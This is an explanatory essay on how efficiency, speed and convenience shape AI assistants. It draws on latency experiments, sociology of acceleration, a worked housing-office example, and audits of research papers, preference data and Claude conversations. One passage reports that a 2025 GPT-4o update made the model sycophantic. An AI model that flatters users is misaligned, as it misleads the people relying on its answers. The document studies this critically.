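This ratio is better than the one that counts letters because it treats quality as part of the output. In ISO's example, where the goal is to print copies of a report, only usable copies count. An evaluator applying the formula to the letters office would count settled cases, provided the office had set that as its goal. If the manager had instead specified "answer all mail the same day", the evaluator could apply the formula just as carefully and judge the assistant a success. ISO acknowledges part of this difficulty, stating that there is no general rule for choosing or combining the measures.

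The second edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines efficiency more loosely, as the resources used in relation to the results achieved, and widens the goals to include personal and organisational outcomes. It treats accessibility and avoidance of harm, including harm to people who never use the product, as outcomes separate from usability. So a product can be highly usable by ISO's definition and still hurt somebody. If two products achieve the same results and satisfy their users equally, the one that takes less time is more usable by definition. A designer who thinks the slower one is better has to show that it achieves some further goal. That is reasonable to ask, but it places the burden of proof only on those who favour the slower product.

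### How milliseconds became money

Kozlowska (2021), in *Slow AI and The Culture of Speed*, summarises the sociologist John Tomlinson's distinction between two kinds of speed. In his account, "mechanical speed" came with industrialisation in the nineteenth century. By about 2000, electronic media had replaced it with "immediacy", in which people expect goods, information and other people to be available at once and without effort. Passengers on a fast train still have to travel, whereas immediacy seems to remove the gap between wanting something and having it, so any remaining wait looks like a fault.

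Web companies have measured the effect of that wait by slowing down their own sites. In *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, Brutlag (2009) reports experiments in which Google delayed search results for some users and compared those users with a group that had no added delay. A 50-millisecond delay had no measurable effect, but a 400-millisecond delay, kept up for six weeks, reduced daily searches per person by 0.59%. The reduction grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the last three. After Google removed the delay, these users still searched 0.21% less than the comparison group over the next five weeks.

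This is a tiny change for any one person, who searches 994 times instead of 1,000 and may not notice why, but it is a lot of business for a company with a huge number of users. Engineers at Microsoft's search engine Bing slowed the site by 100 milliseconds for a tenth of users and by 250 milliseconds for another tenth. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, concluded that every 100 milliseconds saved was worth 0.6% of revenue. They told their colleagues that an engineer who made the servers 10 milliseconds faster more than paid for a year of their own employment. By 2017, 100 milliseconds was worth $18 million a year to Bing, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) in *Speed Matters*. They recommend making delay a "guardrail" measure, which a team watches for damage while it tries to improve something else.

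Other claims about speed were less careful. The blog post *new google study on speed in search* (2009) cites a Google executive's statement that an accidental half-second delay had cut revenue by 20%, far more than in Brutlag's results. In *The Google Gospel of Speed*, Hoelzle promised that Google would not stop "until the web is instant", and cited a car review site whose advertising revenue rose 3% after engineers rebuilt it to load in 1.4 seconds instead of nine. But Web Performance Calendar warns that many such case studies can't separate the effect of speed from that of a redesign. Even good experiments don't show a benefit from speed everywhere. Kohavi and colleagues found no detectable effect when Bing delayed a panel at the right of the page by 250 milliseconds in a test with almost 20 million users.

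It is also unclear what these measures say about users. Brutlag assumes that, other things being equal, more searches mean more satisfied people. That is fairly safe in a delay experiment, because both groups see the same results. It fails badly elsewhere. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug that gave Bing's users very poor results. Searches per person went up by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better by comparison. The engineers then broke the monthly total into parts:

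searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

Bing's engineers try to increase the number of sessions per user, counting a session as over after 30 minutes without activity. They do this because people who come back more often are probably satisfied, whereas more searches per session may mean that people can't find what they want. For speed, the engineers came to rely on "time to success", the time before a user clicks on a result and stays away for at least 30 seconds. Unlike the one-second target for an AI assistant, this measure includes a rough check that the fast answer was useful.

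### Why faster tools leave people busy

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (2005), explains why people often lack time even though machines save so much of it. The total time spent on a kind of task is the number of tasks multiplied by the time each one takes. If an assistant halves the time needed to write a letter and people then write three times as many, they spend 50% more time on letters. Rosa argues that competition increases the number of tasks, because anyone who keeps to the old pace while others speed up falls behind. The extra letters also make more work for the people who receive them.

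Judy Wajcman, another sociologist, puts less of the blame on technology. In *Pressed for Time* (2015), she argues that machines alone don't set the pace of life, and that how rushed people feel depends heavily on whether they have to combine a job with caring for children. If so, slower software would do little for a single parent who is rushed because they have two jobs. Similarly, volunteers in the experiment with silent phones worried about how quickly other people expected a reply. Wajcman seems right that "acceleration" describes some lives much better than others, but Rosa's multiplication still applies to anyone whose workload grows when their tools improve.

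The case for speed is that time is limited and waiting usually wastes it. Kozlowska, who argues for slower AI in decisions about people's work, health or liberty, sees no reason why borrowing an e-book should take five clicks. One reason not to treat speed as good in itself is that an instant reply with errors can waste more time than it saves. Another is that some delay is useful, as when an official stops to check a decision before it takes effect.

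### What critics of convenience object to

The political theorist Thomas Tierney (1990) traces the history of convenience in *A Genealogy of Convenience*. Tierney accepts that a wish to dominate nature may guide the people who develop technology, but argues that convenience guides the people who consume it. Tierney's next book, *The Value of Convenience*, connects this desire for convenience to modern attitudes towards the body, mortality and necessity. On this view, people come to regard the body's ordinary demands, such as having to cook or walk somewhere, as obstacles for technology to remove.

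In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the philosopher Albert Borgmann compares a wood stove with central heating. The stove gave a family warmth, a place to gather and jobs to do, such as cutting the wood, filling the box and lighting the fire. Central heating supplies only the warmth and hides the machinery. Borgmann calls this pattern the "device paradigm", in which a device makes one benefit available instantly, safely and easily, and people lose the skills and company that used to come with it. He wanted people to keep some demanding activities, such as preparing and sharing a proper meal, at the centre of their lives, though he didn't propose going back to stoves.

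Tim Wu, a law professor, made a related argument in a 2018 newspaper essay. Cal Newport's blog post *Tim Wu on the Tyranny of Convenience* summarises it: people increasingly arrange their lives around convenience, which reduces drudgery but can make them less individual. In a later interview for Columbia Magazine, *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, Wu calls Amazon the clearest example of a firm that offers nearly everything a customer wants in one place. Customers can shop elsewhere, but having to type in a card number or open another account discourages many of them. Such a company has reason to make its own service easier to use, but no reason to make it easier to switch to a competitor.

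A further objection is that individually sensible purchases can add up to a result nobody would have voted for, such as a town without shops. *The Myth of Convenience* discusses the writer Colin Horgan's view that people keep choosing convenience because each of them feels it directly, while privacy, democracy and equality remain abstract. The objection is more persuasive than complaints about character because it doesn't require anyone to be lazy or foolish.

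### The case for convenience

Someone has to cut the wood for Borgmann's stove, and a person with arthritis may not be able to. Central heating gives that person a warm house without having to ask a neighbour for help. Software can bring similar benefits. Technology and Society, although generally critical of efficiency, counts AI that helps people with impaired sight or hearing to communicate and find their way among the clearly useful kinds. For these users, "convenience" can understate the benefit, because the saved effort determines whether they can do something alone.

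The same saving is also worth more to people who have less to spare. Half an hour is about 4% of the day for somebody with twelve active hours, but a quarter of it for somebody whose illness leaves them two. Errands that are quick for a household with a car and a washing machine take a poorer one an afternoon of buses and laundrettes. Rich people have always bought convenience by hiring cooks, secretaries and lawyers. A cheap assistant that drafts a letter to a landlord gives a tenant on low pay some of the help an executive gets from a secretary, as long as the letter is good enough to work.

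Electric appliances made laundry much faster. In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu describe a 1940s study in which a farm wife took about four hours to wash a load by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment. But the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan reported in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that American housewives' total hours of housework barely fell as appliances spread, partly because families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes. This is another example of Rosa's multiplication. Still, clean clothes are worth having, and few of these women seem to have wanted to go back to washing by hand.

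Leonard (2026), in *Efficiency Isn't the Point*, grants that sinks and washing machines gave people hours for what mattered more to them, yet later wonders whether "maybe we are supposed to hand wash the dishes". It is easier to find meaning in washing dishes by hand when you can stop. People who bake bread at weekends can buy a loaf on Monday, and they are free to choose the harder way because the easier one exists. Contempt for convenience often comes from people who have that freedom, which is a reason to ask whose effort they are praising and whether that person had a choice. Their comfort doesn't prove them wrong, since a person with central heating can still be right about what families lost when they gave up the stove.

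### Final goods or means?

Philosophers call something a final good if it is worth having for its own sake, and an instrumental good if it is worth having for what it brings. Efficiency is instrumental, as the plantation shows, and so is speed, since getting a wrong answer sooner helps nobody. Convenience has a stronger claim to be final, because painful or tedious effort is bad regardless of what comes of it. Even then, the final good is the relief from pain or tedium, and not all effort is painful or tedious. Leonard quotes an assignment that the novelist Kurt Vonnegut set for some high school students, which was to write a six-line rhyming poem as well as they could, show it to nobody and tear it up. An assistant could produce the poem in a second, but the student would gain nothing, because the purpose of the assignment was the writing itself.

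Efficiency, speed and convenience matter even though they are only means to other ends. Like money, saved time and effort are useful for nearly any purpose, so people can reasonably want more of them before knowing how they will use them. A designer who knows nothing else about the users therefore has a fair reason to prefer the quicker and easier version, but it is a mistake to keep that preference after learning more. Settling 12 cases may be better than settling 14 if the assistant in the letters office lets a clerk with a painful wrist keep working. If the assistant only improves the manager's count of letters, the office has paid for software that helps fewer people.

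## Where do these values enter an AI product?

A city housing office might buy an AI assistant to draft replies to tenants' letters about leaks, rent arrears, transfers to bigger flats and notices to leave. A housing officer would open a letter, read the assistant's draft, change it if necessary and send it. The officers are the users, while the tenants are indirect stakeholders, people whom a product affects although they do not use it.

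Before any officer sees a draft, people at the office and its software supplier make at least six decisions about what the assistant should do well, and they could make all of them without discussing values. They define the problem, choose the training examples and raters, write rules, set the computing time for each answer, design the interface and decide what counts as success.

### The problem, the examples and the raters

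The office tells suppliers that tenants wait three weeks for a reply. That may be true, but stating the problem this way makes speed the thing to improve. Speed is a sensible aim, since three weeks is a long time to wait with a leaking ceiling. But suppose 1,000 letters arrive each month, and 400 of them ask about a repair the tenant has already reported. A fast assistant will answer those 400 sooner, but a web page showing the date of each repair, or another plumber, might prevent most of them. A company that sells drafting software has little reason to suggest hiring a plumber.

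The supplier then fine-tunes a general language model on the office's old letters. If the supplier picks letters that closed a case, it assumes that a closed case is a good result. Some of those letters solved the tenant's problem, but others may only have discouraged the tenant from writing again. For preference training, the supplier pays contractors to compare pairs of drafts. They can tell which draft is clearer and more polite, but without the case file they can't tell whether the tenant owes the rent, so they will tend to reward letters that look finished.

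This training can also turn a moderate preference into a firm habit. Developers commonly assume that a rater's choice depends on the gap between the two drafts' scores:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters prefer a finished letter to a question for the officer in 70% of comparisons. The formula then scores the finished letter about 0.85 points higher. Training favours higher-scoring responses, so the assistant may write the finished letter nearly every time, unless the scoring model learns to score the question higher in the kinds of cases where raters preferred it. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect. The supplier could instead ask experienced officers and tenants' advisers to read the case files and do the rating. Each comparison would cost more, so the supplier would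 get fewer.

Training can also produce habits that nobody wanted. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, reports that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. This broke OpenAI's rules, and the company blamed how it had weighted feedback signals. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour at the time described such behaviour as a mixture of explicit design decisions and their intended and unintended effects. If the assistant finishes every letter, an audit of the preference data might show whether it learned the habit from the raters.

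### What the written rules say

The supplier buys a model that has already learned from its developer's rules. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives reasons for both longer and shorter answers. OpenAI wants the assistant to be thorough, take on laborious tasks and produce something usable at once, such as a complete email, but says that redundant text "wastes the users' time" and the money of developers who pay by length. It also discourages heavy hedging, repeated apologies and trivial clarifying questions.

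Both sets of reasons are partly about saving the user time, since a short answer takes less time to read and a complete email leaves less to write. But OpenAI doesn't treat speed as the only good, and tells the assistant to ask before taking potentially costly actions when an instruction may be mistaken. It also says that when the right balance of cost, speed and quality is unclear, the assistant should agree on one with the user where practical.

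A complete letter is a good default when a tenant asks which day the bins go out. But if a tenant is facing eviction and the file lacks the date of the last payment, the assistant can complete the letter only by guessing or writing around the gap. The supplier could require the assistant to leave a marked space and tell the officer which fact is missing. OpenAI's guidance on length allows this because it has the lowest level of authority, so the business building the product can override it. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a developer forbids its mathematics tutor to give pupils the full solution. The default therefore matters most when the supplier hasn't thought about the question.

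The published rules on engagement are stricter than a company interested only in usage would need. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue as a goal. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model says that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates the company's intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Somebody still has to decide which time on the site is beneficial, and OpenAI acknowledges that the decisions behind helpfulness in general are "inherently value-laden".

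OpenAI and Anthropic also have rules about dependence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section discouraging behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt largely with teenagers, and the company's notes on them mention no change to the guidance on length. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. It permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code but not a lesson in how to write it.

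That test seems useful for the housing office. An officer probably wouldn't mind forgetting how to word a routine acknowledgement, but might well mind losing the ability to tell whether an eviction notice is lawful. All these are statements of intention, though, and OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow its own rules.

### What a second of waiting is worth

The supplier also has to decide how long the assistant may work on each draft. Many current models, called reasoning models, can, before they answer, work through a problem in text the user doesn't see. More reasoning takes more time and often gives a better result.

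Suppose the supplier tests two settings on old letters and measures quality as the share of drafts that get the facts and the law right. Setting A has a quality of 0.70 and takes 2 seconds. Setting B has a quality of 0.85 and takes 12. One way to compare them is to subtract a penalty for time:

score = quality − λ × seconds

The team chooses λ (the Greek letter lambda), which says how much quality it would give up to save one second.

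| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 0.85 − 0.12 = 0.73 | B wins |
| 0.015 | 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67 | 0.85 − 0.18 = 0.67 | Tie |
| 0.02 | 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 | 0.85 − 0.24 = 0.61 | A wins |

The two settings tie at λ = 0.15 ÷ 10 = 0.015, where the penalty for ten extra seconds equals the extra quality of 0.15. The team cannot determine from the test results whether to choose 0.01 or 0.02.

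The value of λ determines how long a team will make officers wait for one more correct letter. Over 100 letters, B produces 15 more correct drafts than A and makes officers wait 1,000 seconds longer, or about 67 seconds per additional correct draft. A team that sets λ at 0.02 will accept at most 50 seconds (1 ÷ 0.02), so it picks A. At 0.01 it will accept 100 seconds, so it picks B. In these terms, 0.02 looks too high for a housing office. If an officer needs ten minutes to correct a wrong letter, λ should be no more than 1 ÷ 600, or about 0.0017, even before considering the effect on the tenant.

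A team can decide how heavily to weigh waiting time without using the formula. If it picks A because A "feels snappier", it has acted as though λ were above 0.015. If it imposes a five-second limit, it will reject B even if B gets every letter right. The formula treats every second of waiting as equally bad, which is often wrong. Officers wouldn't wait at all if the assistant prepared its drafts overnight, although the office would still pay for the computing.

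OpenAI made a similar trade-off publicly when it released o3-pro in June 2025. According to OpenAI, o3-pro used the same underlying model as the existing o3 but spent longer thinking, and expert reviewers preferred its answers in every category tested. The company recommended it for hard questions where reliability mattered more than speed and waiting a few minutes was worthwhile. In January 2026, however, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a later reasoning model, because "we observed users prefer faster responses". It made a further small cut in February. The company described these changes as part of continuing experiments to balance quality and speed, but gave no figure for any loss of quality.

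The January change also mistakenly shortened "Extended" thinking, a setting for people who wanted the model to take more time. OpenAI restored it on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

### Who should set the price?

In *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems*, Cooper, Levy and De Sa (2020) argue that engineers shouldn't settle trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency alone when the stakes are high. They study machine learning systems that run across many computers, using the self-driving car as their main example. They point out that the trade-off is adjustable, and that the right setting depends on the system's goals and surroundings. It could be catastrophic for a car to spend an extra half-second confirming that a pedestrian is directly ahead, but if there is a deep pothole further up the road, it may be safer to slow down and measure it.

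Other fields treat the same trade-off as a matter of public policy. American courts have filing deadlines and speedy-trial rules, which limit how long anyone can spend looking for the truth, and judges can exclude relevant evidence if it would cause too much delay. The US drug regulator usually requires several phases of trials before a medicine goes on sale. The road safety regulator has weaker powers to keep a new car off the market and relies more on recalling faulty ones. People can argue about these arrangements because they know about them. Cooper and colleagues want engineers to build tools that make the trade-offs in computer systems visible too, without expecting lawmakers to master every technical detail.

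A slow letter can't injure anyone the way a vehicle can, but part of the argument still applies to the housing office. The office could use a high λ for acknowledgements and a very low one for letters about losing a home, and the city council could debate that difference without knowing how a language model works. The councillors would still depend on the supplier for the quality figures. If the supplier had counted polite wording as quality, the council would be weighing speed against the wrong thing. Better models will also change the figures, since a new one may be both faster and more accurate than B. The team will then have to choose between speed and quality again, because it can usually give the new model more time as well.

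### The button, the menu and the router

In the supplier's first design, the officer sees a finished draft above a large "Send" button. This design rests on the assumption that the best interface needs the fewest clicks. The designers could instead put the tenant's letter beside the draft, highlight the facts that the draft relies on, and ask the officer to confirm them when the letter could lead to somebody losing their home. They would have to use such checks sparingly. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything.

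The interface also determines which model answers when the user doesn't choose. OpenAI tried to automate that decision in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with a router that sent some questions to a quick model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. In effect, the router determined which questions warranted a longer wait. This was reasonable because most people don't know which model suits which question.

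Fortune (2025) reported an uproar among users after the launch. OpenAI then brought back an older model for some paying customers and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory has studied routers, told Fortune that GPT-5's router might be sending parts of the same query to different models, though he could not confirm it. OpenAI also added a menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

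In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for people on its free and $5-a-month Go plans, but kept it for customers on the $20 and $200 plans. Free and Go users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025) describes Instant as the fastest version and the cheapest to run. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a second-hand summary, reports two effects of the router that help to explain the decision. In four months, it had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% and reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day.

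Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI as saying the change would "maximise choice". Free users could still open a menu and select "Thinking", but their use of reasoning models had been below 1% before the router, so OpenAI could expect nearly all of them to stay with the quick model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that the company should have taught people that a slower answer is often better.

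In March 2026, OpenAI gave free users a newer, smaller reasoning model, but they still had to select it themselves from the same menu. The company limited its July 2026 flagship reasoning model to paying customers. If the housing office couldn't afford the supplier's product and its officers used free accounts instead, they would get the quick setting for both eviction letters and bin collections.

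### What the office counts

After the launch, the office needs to know whether the assistant works. The software already records how many letters each officer sends per hour and what share of drafts they send unedited, so a manager can display both numbers at no extra cost. A manager who judges the assistant by these numbers assumes that less work for the officer is a good result. But officers may send a draft unedited either because it is excellent or because they didn't read it. The office could instead have a housing lawyer check 50 sent letters a month, and could count how many tenants had their problem solved within 30 days, though those figures would cost money and arrive late.

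The measure of success can also lead a supplier to reverse earlier decisions. Suppose the supplier launches with the careful setting B and a rule that drafts must leave gaps where facts are missing. Both will reduce letters per hour, and the gaps will also reduce the share of unedited drafts. A supplier that wants its contract renewed will be tempted to shorten the thinking time and drop the rule. Something similar seems to have happened with OpenAI's router, which got more people to use reasoning models but did badly on the number of daily users.

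In time, people may stop noticing that anyone chose these measures. In *The Gravity of Optimization*, Zheng (2026) uses the title phrase to mean "the tendency for encoded objectives to become defaults we stop questioning". Zheng, a statistician at Columbia University, describes how people test a new tool, notice its failures and argue about whether to use it at all. As the tool becomes smoother and more convenient, they stop arguing and come to see it as infrastructure rather than a series of decisions. A team that never examines its goal still has one, perhaps inherited from the market, a benchmark (a standard test) or whatever was easiest to measure. Zheng compares this to letting go of a stone, since the person who lets go didn't create gravity but did choose to let the stone fall.

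Zheng accepts that automation and optimisation can save time and open up work to more people, and doesn't oppose either. The essay offers no measurements, however, and the GPT-5 launch shows that people can loudly question a default. Those users could compare GPT-5 with the previous version. A housing officer who joins two years after the office starts using an assistant has never seen the office work without it, and a tenant may not know that the assistant drafted their letter. Zheng's account seems more likely to hold for them.

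### Are designers only giving users what they want?

A developer could reply that nobody imposed these values, because the company watched what people did and followed it. This reply has considerable merit. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg gains nothing from a minute of machine reasoning, and web companies that deliberately slowed their services in experiments had already found that people used them a little less. A designer who makes everybody wait for their own good is also imposing a value, and can't assume it is a better one.

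But in the housing office, the supplier can watch only the officers' behaviour. For every 100 letters, setting A saves the officers about 17 minutes of waiting, but 15 more tenants get a letter with a mistake if nobody catches the errors. The officers may sincerely prefer A, as other busy people might, but their preference is very weak evidence of what the tenants would choose.

The developer is harder to answer when the user is also the person affected, as with most people who ask a chatbot a question. Even then, users notice every wait, but they notice the loss of quality only if they know what the slower answer would have been. Someone who gives up after ten seconds has shown a dislike of waiting, not a preference for a 0.70 answer over a 0.85 one. The rise in reasoning use from under 1% to 7% suggests that people's behavior also depends on the default. The higher figure doesn't show what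 they wanted either, because the router was choosing for them. The quick model was also the cheapest to run, so OpenAI had a reason to prefer it whatever its users thought.

The supplier could test the developer's claim fairly cheaply by giving officers both drafts of 50 old letters, with the time each took and the errors marked, and asking which setting they would want as the default. It could ask a group of tenants the same question. If both groups chose A, the two-second draft, for acknowledgements and routine questions, the supplier could reasonably say it was following their preferences. They might still choose B for letters about rent arrears and eviction, and the supplier would have to explain why those tenants should get the two-second draft.

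## What do audits of AI research, training data and assistants find?

The housing office could learn a lot about its assistant by reading a few hundred drafts and counting how many include a question for the officer, how many leave a gap for a missing fact and how many finish the letter without either. Value audits do this on a larger scale, systematically studying which values a text, dataset or AI system expresses. Researchers have audited papers that introduce new AI methods, the data developers use for preference training, and people's conversations with released assistants.

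### What researchers praise in their own work

The best-known audit of research papers, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), covers work from before the chatbot era. It examined 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19, all from two leading machine learning conferences. Six researchers annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, recording every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them.

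The audit found performance, usually meaning accuracy on a standard test, among the values in 96% of the papers, and efficiency in 84%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Some 68% named no social need that the work might meet, and 98% didn't mention possible harm. Papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images were among those that didn't discuss harm. The omission of justice is harder to judge in a paper on a faster method for a routine calculation. Conference papers are short, and researchers write them to persuade reviewers, so the audit is better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what individual researchers cared about.

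Authors who called a method efficient usually meant that it used less of something, such as time, data, memory or energy. Since efficiency is a ratio, people can use an improvement either to get the same result with fewer resources or to get more from the same resources. The authors in this sample mostly wanted to get more. They valued needing few resources in only 15% of the papers where they valued efficiency. Many gave evidence that their method allowed larger models or more data, but none gave evidence that it would reduce carbon emissions or help people with little equipment. One team wrote that its system made better use of a single machine and also "scales to thousands of machines".

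Birhane and colleagues compare this with a paradox that the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865. As steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal, because cheaper steam power found more uses. Economists now call the general pattern the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that never arrives:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

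Suppose an AI company answers 1,000 requests a day using 10 units of energy each, and a new method cuts this to 4 units. If the number of requests stayed the same, the company would save 6,000 of the 10,000 units it uses each day. But using less energy per request may lead to more requests, which would reduce the saving.

| Requests a day with the new method | Energy used | Actual saving | Rebound |
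|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | −2,000 | 133% |

Jevons's paradox is the case in the last row, where rebound passes 100% and total use rises. The audit doesn't show which row describes AI, because it records why authors valued efficiency, not how much computing anyone did afterwards. The extra use isn't necessarily waste, since the extra requests may come from people who couldn't afford the service before.

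Birhane and colleagues also argue that efficiency of this kind favours organisations that already have the most computers. The share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods, which fits their argument but doesn't establish it. A method that lets a company train a larger model may also let a student run a small one on a laptop.

Deciding which values a text expresses takes judgement, and the annotators often differed about individual papers. Their agreement on the values in each paper was 0.45 on a version of kappa, a measure that corrects for luck:

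kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

To see why the correction matters, suppose two readers each find a certain value in 10% of papers. If they marked papers at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both would usually leave the value unmarked. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which researchers usually call moderate. The annotators agreed much better on which values were most common overall, scoring 0.80 on a different scale where 1 is perfect agreement. We can be more confident that performance and efficiency dominated the sample than that any one paper is labeled correctly.

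Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, searched 226,600 computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, built lists of words and phrases that signal each value, and ran the lists over every abstract. Authors in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance, while those in computer vision and other AI fields stressed performance, novelty and methods that work on many tasks. Stressing efficiency therefore looks more like a general habit of computer engineering than something peculiar to AI. In the AI fields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade, perhaps because authors learned to advertise their work more openly.

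This study is much broader than the earlier one but shallower, and its newest abstracts date from 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Birhane and colleagues had tried keyword searches and simple classifiers, and found that these favour values that are easy to spot. The categories are also a problem. *Research Borderlands*, a 2025 study of writing styles in different fields, borrows them from Jiang and colleagues and defines efficiency to include scalability, the ability to handle large amounts of data or many users. That does no harm in a study of writing styles, but anyone who counts efficiency this way can't separate authors who want to use fewer resources from those who want to scale up, which was the most interesting distinction in the original audit.

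### What the preference data contains

Preference data should be closer to an assistant's behaviour than research papers are, because developers use it to adjust the model. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three public datasets in *Value Imprint*: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons from 2021, a collection Anthropic released in 2022, and Alpaca GPT-4 from 2023. All three are old by AI standards, and current assistants have had a good deal of other training.

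The researchers searched philosophy and ethics journals for work on human values and sorted what they found into seven categories. Five annotators then assigned each of 6,501 examples from Anthropic's data to a single category. They put 37% under information seeking, meaning information for immediate practical use, and 31% under wisdom and knowledge. Well-being and peace got 6%, and justice and rights got the smallest share, 3%. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, which they ran on three complete datasets. Wisdom and knowledge was the largest category in all three, with 78% of the WebGPT examples, and justice and rights was the smallest, with between 0.04% and 1.76%. People checked 500 of the classifier's decisions and found 84% correct, but it was noticeably less accurate on well-being and empathy.

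Obi and colleagues worry that assistants trained on such data will be poor at moral reasoning. They may be right, but their figures seem to describe mainly what people asked about. A question about which branch of the American military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge, whatever the assistant replies. The scheme also has no category for efficiency, speed or convenience. An example in which a user asked for the *fastest* way to lose ten pounds was classified under well-being.

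A more serious problem is that preference training depends on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. In Anthropic's data, knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen examples and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice made up 1.76% of both. If those labels are right, the raters' choices barely favoured either value. But the classifier may have missed differences, because it processed at most 128 tokens of each example, roughly 100 words, and the two versions of a conversation in this dataset usually differ only in the assistant's last reply. In longer conversations, it may have processed the same text twice. For the other two datasets, the researchers examined only one answer to each question, so they could not make this comparison.

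A close reading of the data turned up faults, such as an approved answer that played along with a user who wanted to make society worse for women. But to learn whether raters taught an assistant to favor speed, an auditor would have to compare the two answers in each pair. The auditor would count how often raters preferred the shorter answer, and how often they chose a finished letter over a question that would have prevented a mistake. A supplier with its own preference data could count both in an afternoon.

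### What Claude's replies express

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic began with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then gave short labels to the values in each conversation. The team counted values that Claude's replies stated or implied, but counted users' values only when they were stated outright, to protect users' privacy.

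Six values were among the ten most common both in Claude's replies and among the values users stated. Efficiency ranked second among users' stated values and sixth in Claude's replies, where helpfulness ranked first at 23.4%.

| Value | Conversations where Claude expressed it | Conversations where the user stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
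| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.4% |

Efficiency was about equally prominent among Claude's values and its users' values, although it appeared in 6.6% of conversations on Claude's side and 2.6% on the users' side. The labelling model found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users, largely because it applied a stricter rule to users. Efficiency therefore made up about 1.7% of all the values on Claude's side (6.6 ÷ 400) and about 1.8% on the users' side (2.6 ÷ 148). Thoroughness was more than twice as common as efficiency in Claude's replies, whereas users mentioned efficiency more often than thoroughness, so if anything, these users were asking for more efficiency than Claude offered.

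Claude may also have been repeating what users said. When a user stated a value and Claude supported it, Claude expressed the same value about a fifth of the time. The labels don't record who raised the value first.

However, the study probably understates convenience. When Claude writes a complete cover letter without asking anything, the labelling model may record "helpfulness" or "professionalism". Both labels fit, but neither shows that Claude saved the user the effort of deciding what to say. A default that appears in nearly every reply is hard to detect by studying replies, because there are few replies without it for comparison. The team also removed the 56% of conversations that were mainly about facts, where people may most want a quick answer.

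Using Claude to label its own conversations saved people from reading private messages, but it could introduce bias. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to find helpfulness. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time, which is better evidence that the labels are right than that the model caught every value. In 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside groups write questions for Claude to answer about a sample of conversations. This gives outsiders some say in what the audit looks for, although the company's own model still analyzes the conversations.

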